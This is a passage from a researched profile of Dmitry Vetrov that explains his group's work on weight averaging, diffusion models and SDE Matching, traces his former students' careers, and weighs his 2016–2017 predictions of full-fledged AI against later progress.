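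Averaging weights might seem likely to produce nonsense, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. But the averaged networks are all close together. Write $\bar{w}$ for the average of the weights $w_i$, and $\Delta_i = w_i - \bar{w}$ for each network's distance from it. For a prediction $f$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(w_i) - f(\bar{w}) = \Big\langle \nabla f(\bar{w}),\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i \Big\rangle + O(\Delta^2) = O(\Delta^2),$$

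where $\Delta$ is the largest of the distances. The first-order term vanishes because the $\Delta_i$ add up to zero. One network with averaged weights therefore behaves much like an ensemble, a set of networks whose predictions one averages, but costs only as much to run as a single network. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the averaged network gave the same label as an ensemble for 95.26% of images. Successive members of the ensemble agreed with each other on at most 87.33%.

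With the same total training time, averaging raised the accuracy of a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 78.49% to 79.77%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, ten extra passes raised a standard 50-layer network's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97%. The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because the original ImageNet network got no extra training. Another network, trained throughout at a fixed learning rate, was only about 65% accurate at any one moment, but the average of its later states reached 81.7%.

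Izmailov and colleagues explained the gains geometrically. Gradient descent tends to stop near the edge of a broad region of good weights, and averaging moves the solution towards the middle, where a small shift between training data and new data does less harm. Their plots support this explanation, but researchers already disputed whether width explains good performance on new data. Izmailov and colleagues cited an argument by Laurent Dinh and colleagues that no known measure of sharpness, the opposite of width, was satisfactory or could explain that performance alone.

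David Ruppert and Boris Polyak had already proposed averaging the steps of an optimiser around 1990. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) credits the 2018 work with reviving interest in the idea, and lists later uses in semi-supervised learning and low-precision training. The paper also suggests that averaging may partly replace lowering the learning rate. In 2019 Wesley Maddox, Izmailov, Garipov, Vetrov and Wilson used the spread of the weights around their average to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are.

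### Work from Bremen

Much of Vetrov's recent research is on diffusion models. His doctoral student Viacheslav Meshchaninov, who now also works at Constructor University, is the first author of several of these papers, and Vetrov is the last. *Diffusion on language model encodings for protein sequence generation* (2024), by Meshchaninov, Strashnov and colleagues, describes a method for designing new proteins. They presented the work at ICML in 2025 with colleagues from AIRI.

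A protein is a chain of amino acids, which can be written as a string of letters. You can't add a little noise to a letter, so they first used a protein language model to turn each letter into a list of numbers that reflects its context. They then trained a diffusion model to remove noise from these lists. To make a new protein, the model starts from pure noise, removes the noise step by step, and translates the result back into letters.

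On one standard database, the generated proteins scored 83.3 for structural plausibility, compared with 80.7 for the real proteins. The closest rival scored 84.0, but its proteins were far less novel. The new model also solved 19 of 24 problems that required building a protein around a given functional fragment. These scores come from structure-prediction software, so they are not evidence that the proteins would work in a laboratory. The model is small, at 35 million parameters, but that count excludes the protein language model needed to train it, which has 3 billion parameters in its largest version.

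Meshchaninov's group has applied the same approach to ordinary text. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a diffusion model can refine a whole passage at once. In *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) found that they could compress 512 tokens into 16 lists of numbers and recover every token. But points between the encoded passages could decode into gibberish, so to generate good text they also had to train the encoding to be smooth.

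A year later, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder and the diffusion model together in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*. At first this failed, because the encoder could make noise removal trivially easy by shrinking all the numbers it produced towards zero. They fixed this partly by letting the encoder learn to preserve the text before the diffusion model could influence it. The system generated a batch of texts in 40 seconds, while five rival diffusion models took between 97 and 663 seconds. The comparison did not include the conventional language models that most people use, and the system was not especially quick to train.

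Vetrov's work with Naesseth is closer to his earlier Bayesian research. *SDE Matching* (Bartosh, Vetrov and Naesseth, 2025) is about models of data that change over time, such as a person's movements. These models assume a hidden state that changes through a predictable drift and random noise. Training them by variational inference usually requires simulating the hidden state's path step by step, which is slow.

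Bartosh and colleagues instead learned a function that turns random noise directly into a plausible hidden state at any chosen moment. Training can then use one randomly chosen moment per step, without running the simulation. On a synthetic example, each step was about five times faster and training needed about a hundredth as many steps, making it over 500 times faster overall. On recordings of people walking, the error was 4.50, compared with 4.03 for the older method. Both methods used the same number of training steps in that test, so it does not show whether the full speed-up carries over to real data. The paper lists all three authors as contacts, which suggests Vetrov's role was more than nominal.

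### Where the alumni went

Several alumni have gone on to well-known AI laboratories. Figurnov co-wrote DeepMind's 2021 *Nature* paper on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Novikov also went to Google DeepMind, where he was a lead author of the 2025 report on AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve algorithms.

Izmailov was already at Cornell when the weight-averaging paper appeared. He later worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 study of "weak-to-strong generalisation". The study tested whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves.

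Others stayed in Russia or returned. Osokin was at the French research institute INRIA in 2015, and by 2017 was returning to Moscow to become an assistant professor at HSE, where ELLIS still lists him. Alanov took over the HSE centre that Vetrov had founded. Some former students also kept publishing with Vetrov after finishing their theses. Lobacheva, for instance, co-authored a paper with him at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, two years after her thesis.

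## What did he predict about artificial intelligence, and how has it turned out?

HSE University published two forecasts by Vetrov within a few months of each other. The first appeared at the end of 2016, when the university asked its researchers what to expect in their fields in 2017. Vetrov called forecasting "an unforgiving endeavour" and predicted that AI would "unquestionably be developed in the next 5-10 years", or between the end of 2021 and the end of 2026.

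The second is in his 2017 interview with HSE University, where he was then a research professor while also working part-time at Yandex. In about 2003, as a graduate student, he had listed tasks that he thought machine learning could never do. Only two were left by 2017. One was talking to a computer in human language, which he considered almost solved. The other was "full-fledged artificial intelligence", which he expected within ten years "and no later", or by 2027.

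He presented the second forecast as the opinion of scientists, which he shared, but scientists disagreed with one another. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) describes a wide range of views among prominent researchers. Andrew Ng was very pessimistic about human-level AI, Geoffrey Hinton was more moderate, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was optimistic. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a better idea of typical opinion. For that paper, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2016 who, like Vetrov, had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015. On average, they gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45 years. Vetrov may have had a less demanding definition in mind, but he was still well towards the optimistic end.

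### His reasons

Vetrov expected AI soon mainly because of the pace of deep learning. He told HSE that the successes of the previous two years were what made this expectation reasonable, and that the field had achieved more in ten years than in the fifty before. Predicting AI's arrival from the pace of progress also requires an estimate of how much progress remains, which he did not give.

In April 2017 Vetrov thought that researchers had almost solved machine conversation. He was right that machines would learn to converse, but they were much further from it than he believed. The transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, first appeared in a paper that June. In November Amazon awarded its Alexa Prize for conversational systems, and the winning program kept people talking for about ten minutes on average, half the company's target. ChatGPT came out five years later.

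Vetrov gave two more reasons in the forecast for 2017, which HSE University published. He expected the "elements of AI that already exist" to help scientists build the full version faster. He also attributed the field's rapid progress largely to openness, since anyone with basic training could read the methods, download the software and take part. He contrasted this with the space and nuclear programmes of the mid-twentieth century.

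Openness also mattered to his view of Russia. He compared deep learning to HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain launched in 1906 that was so much faster and better armed than its predecessors that it made them all nearly obsolete. Britain had the largest fleet of older ships and so had the most to lose, while its rivals could start again from almost the same position. Vetrov thought deep learning had likewise made older expertise in machine learning nearly obsolete, giving "a second chance to the countries that were lagging". He said Russia had taken the chance, though not right away, and thanks to its large IT companies rather than its universities.

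The comparison is a good one, partly because Britain could build more dreadnoughts than Germany and still had more in 1914. A new technology can wipe out an old lead without giving everyone the means to compete for the next one. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. China therefore best fits Vetrov's description. In Russia, Yandex and Sberbank have built their own language models, but these do not compete with the best American or Chinese ones.

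### The specific forecasts

Besides giving a date for AI itself, Vetrov named several areas in which he expected great advances "in the near future". He gave a date for only one of them, so for the others one can check whether the advance came but not whether it was on time.

He began with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Programs had already mastered Go, and researchers were working on StarCraft, but Vetrov said the main goal was an algorithm that could adapt to a new complex game or environment "on the go". DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019, but it could play only that game, and only after an enormous amount of practice.

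Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Their algorithm learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and found diamonds in the game Minecraft without seeing any human play, but it had to train separately for each task. Later that year DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent built on a language model that could follow instructions in three-dimensional games it had never trained on. DeepMind acknowledged that the agent had a short memory and struggled with long tasks. Agents can now adapt to a new game to some extent, which they could not do in 2016, so this forecast has come only partly true.

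Vetrov also wanted computers to learn a new concept from several examples, as a person does, when the networks of the time needed thousands or hundreds of thousands. Tom Brown and colleagues largely achieved this with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. People now routinely use language models this way.

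They may not learn as a person does, however. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition that ran again in 2025, limit entrants to 100 million words of training text because a child hears no more than that by about the age of 13. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as much text, before it could learn anything quickly.

Vetrov gave a date for one forecast, that neural networks would begin "teaching neural networks", possibly as early as 2017. Training a network requires choosing hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the network does not learn. People chose them by hand or with semi-automatic procedures, which Vetrov considered far from optimal. He wrote that studies from 2016 had shown that an auxiliary network could do most of this work. He compared the prospect to the moment in the industrial revolution when machines started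 to produce machines.

Vetrov did not name the studies, but two from that year fit his description. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule for updating a network's weights with a second, small network, which they trained to read the first network's gradients and output the changes. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had a "controller" network propose a design for another network, trained that network, and used its accuracy as the controller's reward, so that later proposals improved. In July 2017 Zoph, Le and two colleagues reported that a network designed this way had reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, beating the best human designs. Vetrov's date was right. His own group was working on a related problem at the time. Nadezhda Chirkova told HSE that she was trying to select the hyperparameters of language models automatically by combining the group's results with an approach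 from Cambridge.

However, auxiliary networks of this kind did not become the usual way to train large models. AI now helps to build AI mostly through language models that write code and run experiments. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system with Vetrov's former student Novikov as a lead author, found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

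Inventing new methods seems to be harder for AI. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Vetrov's more general claim, that existing AI would speed up work on its successors, has held up well, but people still do an important part of the work.

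Vetrov's remaining forecasts, about generative models, were his most accurate. He expected neural networks to hold conversations, produce speech indistinguishable from a human voice, write long, meaningful texts, and make photorealistic images and video from a description. At the end of 2016, image generators produced small, blurry pictures, and no program could write a coherent page on an arbitrary subject.

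In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character. Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners could not reliably tell copies of particular people's voices from real recordings. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, turns a written description into realistic video with matching speech and sound. Language models routinely write texts many pages long.

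He was less accurate about how businesses would use the technology. Vetrov thought banks and mobile operators could do away with their "expensive and ineffective call centres". In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. In August, after staff reported that calls were increasing, it reversed the decision and apologised. This is only one case, and AI now handles many routine enquiries, but good synthetic speech was not enough to replace these workers.

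### Do the companies have secrets?

Vetrov also wrote that even the top IT corporations had no secrets about deep learning "aside from short-term commercial ones". This was fair in 2016, when Google and Facebook published most of their important methods and gave away the software.

The prediction became less accurate as the models became more valuable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, design, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Other leading developers now publish similarly little about how they train their best models.

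Yet "short-term" may still be right, as one case suggests that secrets last months rather than decades. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and did not explain how to build one. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, with its weights and a description of the training.

However, companies can copy a model's abilities without discovering its methods through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an American official who considered this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. People familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, rivals are keeping up even though the methods have stayed secret.

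Vetrov's remark that any HSE computer science graduate could take part needs a similar qualification. A graduate can still download an open model and do useful research with it, as many of his students have, but training a leading model takes more computing power than any university has. Progress also continued after the largest companies stopped publishing their best methods, so it probably depended less on openness than he thought.

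### Has full-fledged AI arrived?

The first forecast is due by the end of this month, December 2026, and the second in 2027. Both are hard to judge because Vetrov did not define "full-fledged" AI in either text. He listed it as a separate problem from conversation, so a fluent chatbot alone would not have satisfied him. He also did not count the "elements of AI" that already existed. He expected full-fledged AI to be one of humanity's most important achievements and to bring "a powerful leap forward for human civilization".

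Under a loose enough definition of AI, Vetrov's prediction has already come true. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (2023) argued that the leading language models were general because they could handle almost any subject and many kinds of task, including some their developers had not planned for. They compared these models to the first general-purpose computers, which were also slow and unreliable. If they are right, AI arrived about seven years after Vetrov's first forecast, well within the period he predicted. But their argument relies heavily on the abilities of chatbots, and Vetrov seems to have wanted more than that.

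Shane Legg uses a stricter standard, "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*), so he did not think it was already here. By Legg's standard, Vetrov's first forecast will almost certainly fail. The second has a reasonable chance, though somewhat less than 65%, because Vetrov gave the interview before August 2017 and his ten years run out before Legg's deadline.

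Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Today's models don't meet that standard for him, even though they surpass most people at mathematics and programming. He has suggested a test: train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that he expects AGI within two to three years. That would be late 2028 or 2029, after both of Vetrov's deadlines.

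Hassabis's standard is probably closer to what Vetrov meant, since Vetrov expected a "leap forward", and by that standard his forecast was too early. It was also too certain, because "unquestionably" and "no later" left no room for delay and he had not defined what he was predicting. But the forecast may prove to be only a few years off. In 2016 the typical researcher surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave even odds of reaching a harder target within 45 years, and Vetrov's estimate now looks like a much better guide to what was coming.

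Vetrov told HSE in an interview that his students' generation, who heard of new results before their professors did, would announce AI ten years later. Two of the students he praised in that interview, Figurnov and Novikov, later worked at DeepMind.

### Later remarks

Vetrov's later talks are more technical. In *Open problems in deep learning*, slides for a talk at the OpenTalks.AI conference, Vetrov (2018) wrote that neural networks "approach human intelligence on a number of problems", such as describing a picture in words. He gave no date for AI this time. He listed as an open problem that nobody knows how networks reach their decisions, and noted that legal restrictions were likely. The European Union has since passed such a law, the AI Act of 2024, which will require developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the results.

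The outline of his 2020 lecture at the same conference, *Deep learning & Bayesian approach. Оптимизация loss функции сети* ("Optimising a network's loss function"), lists only technical subjects, such as ensembles and uncertainty estimation. Searches turned up no public statement by Vetrov on AI risk or safety, and none on timelines since the release of ChatGPT.
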